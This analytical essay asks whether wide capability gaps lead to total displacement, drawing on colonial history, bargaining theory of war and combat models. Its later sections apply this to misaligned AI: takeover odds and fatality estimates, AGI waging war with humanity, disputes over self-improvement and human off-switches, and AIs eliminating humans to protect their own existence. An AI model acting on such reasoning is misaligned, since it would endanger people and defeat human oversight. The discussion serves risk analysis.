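# Does a large capability gap make conflict between two groups end in total displacement?

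## What a capability gap is and what total displacement means

A capability gap is the difference between two groups in what each member or unit can achieve, whether it comes from technology, skill, organisation or intelligence. Groups have often met across a wide gap, with different outcomes for the weaker one. When the British settled Tasmania in 1803, between 3,000 and 10,000 Aboriginal people lived there. By the early 1830s they had lost almost all of the island to war, disease and exile. The colonial government moved survivors to an internment settlement on Flinders Island, where about 130 of the roughly 180 people held died. The British also came to rule hundreds of millions of people in India, but the population was still overwhelmingly Indian when they left in 1947.

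Both were conquests, meaning that one group took lasting control of another's territory or resources by force or threat. Only Tasmania was a total displacement, in which the stronger group kills or expels the weaker, or reduces it to a remnant, and then holds what the weaker group had.

These two cases can't show how much the size of the gap contributed to the difference in outcome, because they differ in too many other ways. Britain's lead over small communities of hunter-gatherers was wider than its lead over Indian states with cannon and standing armies, which fits the view that larger gaps end worse. But there were also vastly more Indians, and they farmed and paid taxes.

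### Capability and total power

Total power is what a group can bring to bear as a whole, which is roughly its capability per unit multiplied by its numbers and resources. A group can therefore be far ahead in capability and still have less total power. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men and faced an empire of millions. Suppose (these numbers are invented) that each of 500 well-armed men is worth 20 opponents in battle, so that together they are worth 10,000. If the other side can field 100,000 fighters, the 500 have a twentyfold lead in capability but only a tenth of the total power. Each of them would have to be worth 200 opponents for the two sides to be equal.

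So when 500 men bring down an empire, their weapons alone do not explain it. Either the empire never used most of its strength, or the 500 gained more fighters from elsewhere.

The capability gap also depends on distance, because a group can only use the power it can bring to the fight. In its first year or two, the British colony in Tasmania had only a few hundred people, and most of the empire's strength was a very long voyage away.

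The multiplication is crude because it assumes that a group's strength is the sum of its members' strengths. That is about right for soldiers holding a line but wrong for some other kinds of work. A thousand weak chess players do not add up to a grandmaster, and adding soldiers to an army that cannot make gunpowder does not give it that ability. If the gap is in planning or invention, the weaker side's numbers probably offset it less than the multiplication implies.

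### The ladder of outcomes

It helps to rank the possible endings by how much the weaker group still holds:

- Coexistence: both groups keep what they had. They may trade, avoid each other or take no notice of each other.
- Subjugation: the weaker group survives in place under the stronger group's rule.
- Partial displacement: the stronger group takes over some of the weaker group's land or resources, and the weaker group carries on as a people with the rest.
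- Total displacement: the stronger group holds everything, and the weaker group is dead, gone or a remnant.

A conquest can end in any outcome ranked below coexistence. The ranking is based on possession, so it doesn't track deaths very well. An epidemic may kill half of a subjugated people while the survivors stay where they were. A victor may bring about total displacement with few deaths by driving a whole population across a border.

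Extinction is a stricter condition than total displacement. Thousands of Tasmanians today identify as Aboriginal, but the outcome of the 1830s still counts as total displacement because only a remnant of the Aboriginal population survived and the colonists controlled the island.

Displacement can also become more complete over time. In Tasmania, the colonists at first held a small settlement on the coast, and Aboriginal nations held nearly everything else. That was partial displacement at most, but it became total in about three decades. Anyone who counts historical outcomes therefore has to choose a date at which to judge each case, and that choice can change how the case is classified.

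*What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum about artificial general intelligence (AGI), claims that powerful agents with conflicting goals overwhelmingly settle into mutualism, conflict avoidance or indifference, all of which count as coexistence here. The claim is about mutually powerful agents, and it is plausible for parties that can seriously hurt each other. It offers little reassurance to the weaker group when the gap is large, because that group may have no way to make fighting damaging for the stronger one.

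### From gap to displacement in four steps

A gap can lead to total displacement by two routes. On one, the groups fight, the stronger side wins, and the winner removes the loser. On the other, nobody goes to war and the weaker group loses its place anyway, for instance because the stronger group outbids it for land or simply outgrows it. That gives four chances to estimate:

- *f*, the chance that the groups fight;
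- *w*, the chance that the stronger side wins if they do;
- *r*, the chance that a victorious stronger side removes the loser;
- *q*, the chance of total displacement if they never fight.

Put together:

chance of total displacement = *f* × *w* × *r* + (1 − *f*) × *q*

(This ignores a weaker group that wins its war and loses its land later on. A group that gives in to a threat without fighting falls under *q*, although the stronger side then faces the same choice about what to do with it as a victor would.)

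The question is about how conflict ends, so we take the fighting as given. That makes *f* equal to 1 and removes *q*, leaving *w* × *r*, where *w* concerns who wins and *r* concerns what the winner does next.

Taking the fighting as given makes history harder to interpret, because wars across a wide capability gap are not a random sample of all meetings across such a gap. A group that can see it will lose has good reason to come to terms if the other side offers any. The wars that did happen may therefore lean towards cases in which the stronger side wanted the land itself and had no terms to offer. If so, the share of these wars that ended in displacement overstates the effect of the gap itself.

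An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on *r*. When the gap is small, the stronger side wins 55% of the time and removes the loser after 5% of its victories. When the gap is large, the stronger side wins 95% of the time. If the loser lives on land that the winner wants empty, removal follows 30% of those victories. If the loser is useful as a source of taxes or labour, removal follows only 2%.

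| Invented case | Stronger side wins (*w*) | Winner removes loser (*r*) | Total displacement, given conflict (*w* × *r*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small gap | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.0275 |
| Large gap, loser in the way | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.285 |
| Large gap, loser useful | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.019 |

Whether a larger capability gap makes total displacement more or less likely can depend on what the winner wants from the loser. When the loser is in the way, the larger gap makes total displacement about ten times as likely as the small gap does. It makes total displacement less likely when the loser is useful, even though the stronger side almost always wins with the larger gap.

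This happens because a side that is slightly ahead already wins more than half the time and *w* cannot exceed 1, so going from a small gap to an overwhelming one cannot even double *w* (1 divided by 0.55 is about 1.8). By contrast, *r* changes fifteenfold between the two large-gap rows. In this example, the large gap raises the danger only if *r* is above roughly 0.029.

The example lets *r* vary freely, but in reality the gap may raise or lower *r*.

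A larger gap could lower *r*, because a group with an unassailable lead doesn't need to kill to secure victory or to remove a remaining threat afterwards. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, a set of rough estimates from an AI safety organisation, argues that less powerful AIs would be likely to kill a larger share of people during a takeover, because they would find it harder to ensure victory otherwise. They might also keep killing afterwards, since the survivors would still pose some threat.

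A larger gap could also raise *r* by making the loser useless to the stronger party. The stronger party's *independence* is the share of its full output that it could still produce without the weaker party. The British in India had very low independence, since Indians produced most of what the British took from the country. If a wide enough gap pushes independence close to 1, no loser is useful any longer, and the bottom row of the table stops applying to anyone.

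Usefulness also matters for displacement without war. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies, states and cultures have stayed in line with human interests only because they needed human participation to work. Once machines do the work better, decision-makers face pressure to use fewer people, and those who resist lose out to those who don't. People might try to protect their economic position through the state, but the companies replacing them would also use their growing wealth to influence it. None of this requires a battle, or even a coordinated attempt by AIs to seize power. The endpoint they describe is a permanent loss of human influence, which would leave humans depending on the goodwill of a system that no longer needed them. That by itself is closer to subjugation than to total displacement.

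### Why people ask the question about AI

In November 2026 Buck Shlegeris, the chief executive of Redwood Research, compared the dawn of misaligned superintelligence to the European colonisation of the Americas, according to a one-line paraphrase in The New York Sun. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than humans at nearly everything, and it is misaligned if it pursues goals that its developers did not intend. The comparison puts humanity in the position of the Indigenous peoples. It makes fairly clear who would win, but much less clear what *r* would be, because colonisation left some peoples of the Americas under European rule and all but eliminated others.

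The choice of analogy can determine the answer. *Precedents for the unprecedented*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, uses colonial Australia, where settlers seized land and devastated Aboriginal communities while treating their values and institutions as negligible. Someone who reasons from Australia has more or less assumed that humans would be in the way, while someone who starts from British India has assumed that they would be useful.

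Both analogies may also understate the gap that some researchers have in mind. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, warned in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026) that AI agents could soon number in the billions, outperform the most capable people in nearly every field and think far faster than they do. Unlike 500 men facing an empire, those agents would be ahead in both capability and numbers. Christiano put the chance of an AI takeover at roughly even if developers build AI as fast and as easily as they can. In a podcast interview written up as *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he estimated a 1 in 3 chance that, without a slowdown, superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government will exist within a year.

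A takeover estimate covers whether the gap opens, whether AIs try to use it and whether they win, but not what they do with humans afterwards. Redwood Research estimates that separately. It guesses that if misaligned AIs did take over, about half of the people alive would die in expectation, and human extinction would be about 25% likely. "Takeover" there means seizing effectively all power, so humans would be subjugated or worse even if everyone lived. The chance of total displacement should be somewhat above 25%, because its notes include the possibility that AIs destroy the biosphere but keep humans alive in a shelter, and those people would have lost what they held.

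These figures are uncertain. The notes are, by their own description, low-effort and about a very speculative topic. They give perhaps an 85% chance that AIs would have at least a small motivation to keep humans alive. A commenter who accepted much of the reasoning put the chance that AIs would care even a little at no more than 10–15%.

The same disagreement came up when the AI researchers Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil debated the future of AI on a podcast. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) writes that an important crux was how well AIs would treat humans if they far outnumbered humans and had far more cognitive power, and how relevant it is that today's AIs mostly seem nice.

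## Whether a larger gap makes war more likely

The chance that the two groups go to war is *f*. A wide capability gap could raise *f*, because the stronger side can expect to win. But it could also lower *f*, because the weaker side can expect to lose and so has a reason to hand over in advance much of what the war would take. Which effect is stronger depends on what peace could offer each side.

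### The bargaining range

The political scientist Fearon (1995) argued in *Rationalist Explanations for War* that, because war destroys things both sides value, both would do better to agree beforehand on whatever division the war would lead to. Explaining a war therefore requires showing what stopped the two sides from making a deal, as well as what one side stood to gain from fighting.

In his example, two people can keep $100 if they agree on how to split it. If they fight instead, each pays $20 and has a 50% chance of winning the whole $100. Fighting is therefore worth $30 to each, and any split between $31/$69 and $69/$31 is better for both. The bargaining range is the set of peaceful splits that both sides prefer to fighting.

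For uneven sides, it is easier to use the version in Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*. Groups A and B are in dispute over something worth 1 in total. If they fight, A wins with probability *p*, the winner takes everything, and the war destroys a fraction *d* of it. (When A is the stronger side, *p* is the same thing as *w* in the earlier formula.)

- Fighting is worth *p*(1 − *d*) to A, so A accepts any share above that.
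- Fighting is worth (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*) to B, so B accepts any share for A below 1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*).
- Subtracting the lower limit from the upper one leaves *d*.

The range is as wide as the fraction that war would destroy, whatever *p* is.

| A's chance of winning (*p*) | Fraction destroyed (*d*) | Shares for A that both sides prefer to war | What B keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.40 to 0.60 | 0.40 to 0.60 |
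| 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.76 to 0.96 | 0.04 to 0.24 |
| 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.931 to 0.951 | 0.049 to 0.069 |

When A's chance of winning rises from 50% to 95%, the range of deals both sides would accept stays just as wide, although those deals are much worse for B. The range shrinks only when war does less damage. In the last row, it is two percentage points wide, and the most B can hope to keep falls from 24% to about 7%.

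A capability gap narrows the range only if it also makes war less destructive. It may well do so, because a side that wins in a week destroys less than one that wins in ten years.

The model assumes that the sides can divide what they are fighting over. Fearon thinks they usually can, since states have often sold land or added money to a deal. The United States, for example, bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia. Powell argues that a bargain exists even for something indivisible, because the two sides could hold a lottery that gave each the same chance of winning as a war would, without the damage. But the loser would have no reason to honour the result.

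### What the stronger side demands

If a bargaining range always exists, wars need some other explanation, and Fearon offers two main ones. Each side may have private information about its strength or willingness to fight, and a reason to bluff about it. Or there may be a commitment problem, where one side cannot credibly promise to keep to the terms later.

Bluffing matters because the stronger side has to guess how much it can ask for. In the appendix to his paper, Fearon analyzes a game in which each side has its own cost of war, and A makes a single take-it-or-leave-it demand without knowing B's cost. If A demands more, it gets more when B gives in, but B is also more likely to fight.

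Suppose B's cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 0.4 of what is at stake (an invented range). Fearon's solution then gives these results:

| A's chance of winning | A's cost of war | A's best demand | Chance of war |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 25% |
| 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.69 | 47.5% |
| 0.95 | 0.20 | everything | 12.5% |
| 0.95 | 0.02 | everything | 12.5% |

When the sides are even, reducing A's losses from war to a low level nearly doubles the chance of war, because A then risks a larger demand. When A has a 95% chance of winning, it demands everything at either level of losses. B then resists only if its own losses from war would be less than 0.05, the value of its 5% chance of winning. In this example, the larger gap makes war less likely, but peace leaves B with nothing.

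That result depends heavily on what "everything" means. B's reason to give in is whatever it would keep by doing so and lose by fighting. If A wants tribute or obedience, that includes the lives of B's people, so giving in makes sense. If A wants B dead or gone, B has little to lose by fighting and will fight at almost any odds. A demand for total displacement can therefore produce a war across a gap so wide that B would have accepted subjugation without resisting.

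Weaker groups also fight over much smaller demands. In 1939 the Soviet Union asked Finland for some tiny islands that Stalin seems to have thought necessary for the defence of Leningrad. Finland refused, and war followed. Fearon argues that the Finns could not trust Stalin to stop there, since the islands would have strengthened his position for the next demand. He also suggests that small groups such as the Finns and the Chechens may fight a losing war to earn a reputation for being hard to subjugate.

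### Power and the current division

In the ultimatum game, what B held before the demand made no difference. *Stability and the Distribution of Power* (Powell 1996) adds the existing division to the model. Two states take turns proposing how to divide a territory, of which A currently holds a share *s*, and either can attack instead of answering a proposal. A state is dissatisfied if it would rather fight than keep its current share, and at most one of the two can be dissatisfied at any time.

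If each state knows how much the other would lose by fighting, they never fight, because the satisfied state gives up just enough land to prevent war. War becomes possible when the satisfied state has to guess how much the other would lose. A larger offer makes war less likely, but it gives up land that the other state might not have fought for, so the satisfied state usually does best by offering less and accepting some risk of war.

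Powell solves the case in which each side's cost of war could be anything from 0 to 1 with equal likelihood. The chance of war is then

|*p* − *s*| − |*p* − *s*|²

as long as the difference between *p* and *s* is no more than one half. Beyond that, it stays at 25%. (The 25% comes from the assumed spread of costs, so only the shape of the curve is informative.)

Under the formula, two equally wide capability gaps can carry very different risks of war. Settlers who would win 95% of wars but hold 5% of the land face the maximum chance of war, 25%. If they hold 90% of the land a century later and their advantage is unchanged, the chance is under 5%. Two equally strong groups have a chance of war just under 25% if one of them holds 95% of the land. The risk is zero when each side's share of the land matches its chance of winning, and Powell shows that this holds under many other assumptions about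 costs and preferences.

A wide gap is thus most dangerous soon after contact, when the stronger group could take far more than it already holds. In the model, the danger passes once the weaker group has lost most of what it had, through war or concessions.

### Parity and preponderance in the record

Scholars of international relations have debated for decades whether war is less likely under parity, when two states are about equally powerful, or preponderance, when one is much stronger. Supporters of preponderance argue that the stronger state doesn't need to fight and the weaker one would be foolish to, while supporters of parity argue that equal strength restrains both states' demands. Powell points out that both effects are real and that they change the risk of war in opposite directions. As one state weakens, it becomes more willing to accept any given demand, but the other state also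 demands more.

The statistical studies he reviews contradict one another. Siverson and Tennefoss found parity more peaceful, while Kim and Moul found preponderance more peaceful. Singer, Bremer and Stuckey found that parity was safer in the nineteenth century and preponderance in the twentieth. Maoz found no significant relation, and neither did Bueno de Mesquita and Lalman. Mansfield found that war was least likely at both extremes. Stuart Bremer's later study of pairs of states, published in 1992, found fewer wars where one side was overwhelmingly stronger.

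Powell argues that these studies reached conflicting results because they generally did not account for the existing division of benefits. If the danger of war comes from a mismatch between each side's power and its share of the benefits, studies that measure only power will produce different results in different samples. He admits he has no good way to measure the mismatch, so his explanation remains untested.

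There may also be a limit to how well any such measure could predict war. *War Is in the Error Term*, a reply to Fearon, argues that the conditions he identifies are necessary for war but not sufficient. Whether a particular dispute that met them turned violent would then be a matter of chance.

For very wide gaps, a bigger problem is that the studies count wars between states, and several count only wars among great powers. The conquest of Tasmania could not appear in such data. Even if preponderance keeps the peace between, say, France and Belgium, we can infer little from that about what happens when a state meets people it doesn't recognise as a state.

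### Raids and the advantage of striking first

Among chimpanzees, by contrast, a larger imbalance in numbers seems to make attacks more likely. The primatologist Richard Wrangham proposed the imbalance-of-power hypothesis to explain why male chimpanzees kill members of neighbouring communities. Chimpanzees travel in parties of changing size, so a group of males sometimes meets a lone neighbour. According to the hypothesis, they attack then because the victim has almost no chance of hurting them. Observed killings fit this pattern, with the attackers usually outnumbering the victim heavily.

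In the terms of the bargaining model, an attacker among these animals expects to lose almost nothing by fighting. The animals also can't negotiate. A chimpanzee can't offer a strip of forest in exchange for its life, so there is no bargaining range, and attacking is worthwhile whenever the likely gain is larger than the risk. The hypothesis therefore fairly describes what to expect when the stronger side can't make deals with the weaker or doesn't want to.

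But the imbalance in a raid is not a capability gap between the two communities, which may be equally large and strong. Either can lose a member who wanders off alone. The raiders have a local and temporary advantage that disappears if they hold back. This is closer to what strategists call a first-strike advantage.

Fearon illustrates the human version with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but both prefer living in peace to a fair gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other's promise to leave him alone. Expecting to meet again doesn't help either, because a man who is killed cannot retaliate later.

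In Powell's 2006 version, no peace between two such parties is stable if the first-strike advantage exceeds *d*/(1 − *d*), where *d* is the share of the stakes that war destroys. The first-strike advantage is how much better a side's chance of winning is when it attacks than when the other side does. The threshold is 25 percentage points if war destroys a fifth of what is at stake, and just over two points if it destroys a fiftieth.

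Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages explain many human wars by themselves. Even in July 1914, when European leaders held extreme views about the benefits of attacking first, he finds no sign that they thought war inevitable for that reason. After all, they had lived in peace with the same weapons until then. He thinks it more likely that first-strike advantages narrow the range of settlements both sides would accept, which makes other causes of war harder to overcome.

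### A growing gap and a settled one

The models so far treat *p* as fixed, but many capability gaps grow over time. If A is getting stronger, it can promise today to accept half, but it will have no reason to keep that promise once it could win more than half by force. B knows this and may prefer to fight now, while its chances are better, which scholars call preventive war.

To derive Powell's condition for war, suppose that A's chance of winning is about to rise from *p* to *p* + Δ and then stay there, and that both sides care about the long run.

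- If B fights now, it can expect (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*).
- If B waits, A will later insist on at least (*p* + Δ)(1 − *d*), which leaves B with at most 1 − (*p* + Δ)(1 − *d*).
- Fighting now is better for B if Δ(1 − *d*) is greater than *d*, which means that Δ must exceed *d*/(1 − *d*).

This is the same threshold as for a first strike. Powell argues that the two problems are the same, because a side that holds back from attacking lets power shift to the other side.

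Suppose A and B are equally likely to win a war, and war would destroy a fifth of what they are fighting over. B can expect 0.40 of the original value by fighting now. If A's chance of winning is about to rise to 0.7, B can get up to 0.44 by waiting, so it waits. If that chance is about to rise to 0.8, waiting would leave B with at most 0.36, so it attacks.

Fearon stresses that B attacks because it fears the peace it would have to accept, not because it expects A to attack later. He applies this to Germany in 1914, whose leaders worried about the growth of Russian military power and how far Russia would then push in the Balkans. He thinks this worry made them much more willing to risk a war, but wasn't enough to cause it.

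By the same arithmetic, a settled gap is safer than a growing one. If war destroys a fifth, no further growth by A can push B into a preventive war once A's chance of winning is above 0.75, because that chance can rise by less than 0.25. If war destroys only a fiftieth, the threshold is about 0.98. The danger is greatest earlier, when the sides are still fairly close but B can see that A will soon pull ahead. B is then the likely attacker, and it may win because it attacks before the gap has fully opened.

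Speed matters as well as size. A rise from 0.5 to 0.95 in one jump is far above the 25-point threshold. If the same rise happens in ten small steps, no single step crosses the threshold, so the model predicts peace even though B ends up just as weak.

A rising side that wants to avoid an attack can limit its own growth or give some of its new strength away. Fearon notes that European powers sometimes did this in the era of balance-of-power politics, when a state that gained territory would let its rivals take some too.

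Even when the gap is stable, the stronger side still has one motive for war. Powell observes that most models ignore the resources needed to stay armed. If A has to guard its position against B forever, it may prefer to fight one war to remove the threat. A wide gap reduces the resources A needs for that war, although it should also reduce the resources A needs for guarding.

### Humans and AI

In *Will AI and humanity go to war?*, the philosopher Goldstein (2026) applies this theory to artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human capabilities). He assumes that such systems would have goals that conflict with ours, reason strategically and have roughly human-level power. He treats them as one party to the conflict, but allows that it could be anything from a single agent to a loosely coordinated insurgency. He gives three reasons why the usual causes of peace may be missing.

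The two sides may fail to reach a deal because they disagree about who would win. In Powell's version of the model, a deal becomes impossible when the two sides' estimates of their own chances add up to more than 1/(1 − *d*), where *d* is the share of what is at stake that war would destroy. If war would destroy a fifth, the limit is 1.25. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff gave his own side a fifty-fifty chance. Those estimates add up to about 1.5, so a deal would have been possible only if war would destroy more than a third of what was at stake.

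Goldstein expects humans and AIs to disagree unusually widely about their chances of winning. Benchmark scores don't translate into odds in a war, nobody has fought a war of this kind, and a weapon that kills people may do nothing to software. He also thinks many people will assume AIs can only be docile, and will in effect put humanity's chance of winning at 1. If AIs then gave themselves only a 30% chance, the two estimates would add up to 1.3, which is above the 1.25 limit.

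Talks might not resolve a disagreement about who would win. Fearon writes that he knows of no clear case in which leaders took a rival's firmness as a sign that their own side was more likely to lose. A wide gap that both sides can see should prevent wars caused by this disagreement, since their estimated chances of winning would add up to about 1. The danger is greater when only the stronger side knows about the gap.

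Goldstein's next reason is that power could shift quickly toward AI. AI systems improve predictably as developers use more data and computing power, they sometimes gain abilities suddenly, and they may eventually speed up their own development. Humans would then be in B's position, expecting to lose ground quickly and unable to rely on a weaker AI's promises about what a stronger one will do. Goldstein suggests capping the growth of AI capabilities, which in the model keeps Δ below the threshold.

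He adds that some of what the two sides would bargain over is itself a source of power, such as whether AIs may improve themselves and whether humans keep an off-switch. He sees no obvious compromise on self-improvement, because even a limited right to it would shift some power. That seems too pessimistic about avoiding war. Powell describes a result of Fearon's in which states bargaining over territory that brings military strength never fight, provided that each small concession changes the odds of winning only slightly. Self-improvement could fit that description if the two sides could agree on small steps and check them. An off-switch fits it badly, because it either works or it doesn't. Even small steps would give humans no way to stop losing power, because each concession makes the next demand harder to refuse.

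His remaining reason is the lack of focal points, meaning obvious stopping places that both sides expect each other to respect, such as a coastline or the line between soldiers and civilians. He describes a game in which each side chooses limited or total war. Both get 0.4 if both hold back and 0.1 if neither does. If only one holds back, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. A side then does better by holding back only if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do the same. Human enemies often have reason to think so, because each has cities and civilians that the other could hit, but AIs may have neither.

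Missing focal points matter more for how a war ends than for whether it starts, so they raise *r* more than *f*. The game also assumes that each side can hurt the other badly, which may not be true when the capability gap is wide.

The Debrief's *Conflict or Coexistence?*, a news article about Goldstein's paper, reports that he thinks conflict becomes rational for AIs once they control enough resources to outweigh the advantage humans have from building them to be shut down. *War or peace between humanity and artificial intelligence* (Totschnig, 2025) argues that other writers have neglected the possibility that an AI might try to eliminate humans because it sees them as a threat to its existence. On either account, humans still have enough power to be dangerous. The motive Totschnig describes should weaken as the gap widens, unless humans could build a rival AI.

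### When the gap is extreme

Goldstein limits his analysis to AIs of roughly human-level power. He writes that strategic models would be pointless for far stronger systems, just as they are for people stepping on ant-hills, because the stronger side loses less from conflict as the gap becomes extreme.

This can be tested with Fearon's version of the model, which keeps each side's costs separate. If A would win a war with probability *p*, it will not accept less than *p* minus its own cost of war, so the most B can keep in any deal is 1 − *p* plus A's cost. B can keep up to 0.24 if A wins 95% of the time at a cost of 0.19, but at most 0.002 if A wins 99.9% of the time at a cost of 0.001.

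At extreme disparity, the bargaining range still exists but is so small that almost anything can outweigh it. If A loses more than 0.001 by negotiating with B and checking that B keeps its word, A does better by taking what it wants. Goldstein is right that bargaining offers the weaker side very little at that point.

His reason for it is less secure, because two kinds of cost need not shrink as the gap widens.

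The first is what A gives up by going to war. In Fearon's model, costs are relative to what the winner stands to gain, so a side that wants nothing from the other has a high relative cost of war even if it would suffer almost no damage. A much stronger side may therefore destroy the weaker one or ignore it, just as people step on some ant-hills but walk past most of them because there is usually nothing there that they want.

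The second is the loss of whatever the weaker group produces. If A's independence is 0.7, A would lose 30% of its output by wiping B out, even if B never fought back.

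## How an advantage in capability becomes victory

The bargaining models take each side's chance of winning as given. Economists calculate that chance from the two sides' strengths, using a formula called a contest success function. *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions* (Hirshleifer, 1989) compares the two standard forms.

The ratio form comes from the economist Gordon Tullock. If the two sides have strengths *x* and *y*, the first side's chance of winning is

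*x*ᵐ / (*x*ᵐ + *y*ᵐ)

Strength here means total power, and the exponent *m* sets how decisive a lead is.

| *m* | Chance of winning when twice as strong | Chance of winning when ten times as strong |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 59% | 76% |
| 1 | 67% | 91% |
| 2 | 80% | 99% |
| 3 | 89% | 99.9% |
| 10 | 99.9% | almost 100% |

A side with twice the strength loses a third of the time when *m* is 1, but only about one time in a thousand when *m* is 10. When *m* is high, most of the benefit comes from the first, small increases in the lead. With *m* at 3, going from equal strength to a twofold lead raises the chance of winning by 39 percentage points, and going from a twofold to a tenfold lead raises it by only 11 more.

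In the difference form, the chance of winning depends on how far ahead a side is in absolute terms:

1 / (1 + exp[*k*(*y* − *x*)])

Here *k* serves the same purpose as *m*. At 0.04, the value Hirshleifer uses in his examples, 20 fighters against 10 win 60% of the time, 100 against 50 win 88%, and 200 against 100 win 98%, although the ratio form would treat all three as the same twofold lead. Which form is right depends partly on how luck works. Ewerhart and Sun, in *The n-player Hirshleifer contest*, point out that models of conflict often assume luck multiplies a side's strength, but luck that adds or subtracts a fixed amount may be just as plausible. Luck worth ten fighters can reverse a skirmish between 20 and 10, but it hardly matters when 2,000 meet 1,000.

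The two forms also give different results for a group that doesn't resist. It loses everything to any opponent, however small, in the ratio form, but keeps something in the difference form. In Hirshleifer's example of the difference form, one side values the prize at 400 and the other at 100. The first commits about 66 units of effort, while the second does best by committing none and still keeps about 7% of the prize. He reasons that locating and extracting everything takes effort even for an unopposed victor.

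He expects the ratio form to fit open battlefields, where both sides have full information and weapons stay effective. He expects the difference form to fit wars with refuges, poor information and victors who get tired or distracted. Beating an army is often closer to the open battlefield, while controlling a country is usually closer to the second kind of war.

### Lanchester's laws

Neither formula shows how to weigh better fighters against more fighters. The British engineer Frederick Lanchester addressed that problem in 1916 with equations for how two forces wear each other down. The equations include no element of chance, so the side with more fighting strength always wins. As Hirshleifer notes, this makes them equivalent to the ratio form with an infinite *m*.

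Let *x* and *y* now be the numbers of fighters on sides X and Y. Each fighter on X kills opponents at rate *a*, and each fighter on Y at rate *b*.

Suppose first that everyone can see and shoot at everyone else. X then loses *by* fighters per minute, and Y loses *ax*. Dividing one rate by the other gives

d*x*/d*y* = *by*/*ax*, so *ax* d*x* = *by* d*y*

Integrating both sides shows that *ax*² − *by*² stays constant throughout the battle. If it is positive at the start, X still has fighters left when Y has none. Under this square law, a force's strength is its effectiveness per fighter multiplied by the square of its numbers. Numbers are squared because a larger force fires more shots and also spreads the enemy's shots over more people.

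If the two sides fight hand to hand in a narrow pass, only equal numbers can be in contact while the rest wait behind them. X and Y then lose fighters in the fixed ratio *b* to *a*, however many are waiting, so *ax* − *by* stays constant. This is the linear law, under which a side's strength is its effectiveness multiplied by its numbers. It also applies when both sides fire blindly into an area, because a denser crowd of targets takes more hits.

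A heavily outnumbered force needs a much greater advantage in effectiveness under the square law than under the linear law. If 500 fighters face 50,000, they are outnumbered 100 to one. For the sides to be equal, each of the 500 has to be 100 times as effective as an opponent under the linear law and 10,000 times as effective under the square law.

The earlier calculation about Cortés assumed the linear law, under which each of 500 men had to be worth 200 opponents to match 100,000. Under the square law, each man would have had to be worth 40,000 opponents.

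Few weapons could make up a gap like that, but poor coordination among the 50,000 could narrow it. If they arrive in 100 separate groups of 500 and fight one group at a time, their combined strength under the square law is 100 × 500², or 25 million, compared with 2.5 billion if they arrive together. The 500 then need an advantage of only 100 to one, as they would under the linear law. Walls and narrow streets also help a small force by limiting how many opponents can reach it at once.

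Firearms seem to move battles closer to the square law, which favours numbers. But both laws assume that each side can hit the other. When riflemen face people with spears, *b* is close to zero until the spearmen get within range, so neither law describes the fighting before then.

### Three colonial battles

Three battles from the late nineteenth century show how much this depends on the circumstances. The figures below are the usual rough estimates, and those for the African armies are especially uncertain. The last column shows how much more effective each fighter on the better-armed side had to be for the two sides to be evenly matched.

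| Battle | Better-armed side | Opponents | Killed on better-armed side | Killed among opponents | Advantage needed per fighter (linear law / square law) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isandlwana, 1879 | 1,800 | 20,000 | 1,300 | 1,000–2,000 | 11 / 120 |
| Adwa, 1896 | 17,000 | 100,000 | 6,000 | 4,000–5,000 | 6 / 35 |
| Omdurman, 1898 | 25,000 | 50,000 | 50 | 10,000 | 2 / 4 |

At Omdurman, in Sudan, an Anglo-Egyptian army under Herbert Kitchener waited with the Nile at its back, supported by artillery, machine guns and gunboats. The Mahdists, who ruled Sudan, attacked across open ground, and most of those who died never got close. About 200 Mahdists died for each of Kitchener's soldiers killed. That ratio implies each of his soldiers was about 200 times as effective as an opponent under the linear law, and about 400 times under the square law. Either advantage was far larger than the army needed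 to win.

At Isandlwana, in southern Africa, British troops with modern rifles faced a Zulu army that fought mostly with spears. The British commander had marched off that morning with about half of his column, and the men left behind had not fortified the camp. They fought in a thin line, which the Zulus got around. Once the fighting was hand to hand, the rifles gave the British little advantage beyond their bayonets.

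Less than six months later, at Ulundi, about 5,000 troops on the British side formed a tight square and beat a Zulu army perhaps three times as large, losing about a dozen men. The British had more artillery this time and two Gatling guns, but the main change was that the Zulus could no longer reach them.

Adwa is different because the gap in weapons was small. The Ethiopian emperor, Menelik II, had acquired many modern rifles and some artillery. The Italian brigades also lost touch with each other while marching through mountains at night, so the Ethiopians could fight them separately. If 17,000 men are split into three equal groups that meet the whole enemy army one after another, the advantage they need under the square law triples from about 35 to about 104.

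These battles can't show how large a gap guarantees victory, because the better-armed side won only the one in which it was least outnumbered. Most of Kitchener's soldiers were Egyptian or Sudanese, so Britain had made up part of the difference in numbers by recruiting locally, as the Spanish had in Mexico.

A side that can survive more defeats is also more likely to win a war, even if it is no better in battle. Suppose (with invented numbers) that each side has an even chance of winning each battle, but the weaker side collapses after one defeat and the stronger side only after three. The stronger side then loses the war only if it loses the first three battles, so it wins 87.5% of the time. Britain could replace the army it lost at Isandlwana, but the Zulu kingdom could not replace the one it lost at Ulundi. The number of defeats a country can take also depends partly on politics. Italy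 had the people and money for another army after Adwa, but its prime minister resigned and his successor made peace.

### Beating an army and controlling a population

The difference between these two achievements is clearer in later wars. The United States won most of its large battles in Vietnam and still left without getting what it wanted. Arreguín-Toft (2001), in *How the Weak Win Wars*, tried to find out how common such results are. For each war since 1800, he multiplied each side's population by the size of its armed forces. He then halved the stronger side's total to allow for its commitments elsewhere, and kept the wars in which it was still at least five times ahead. In the 200 wars covered by his 2005 book of the same name, the stronger side won 71.5% of the time, but its success rate declined steadily over time.

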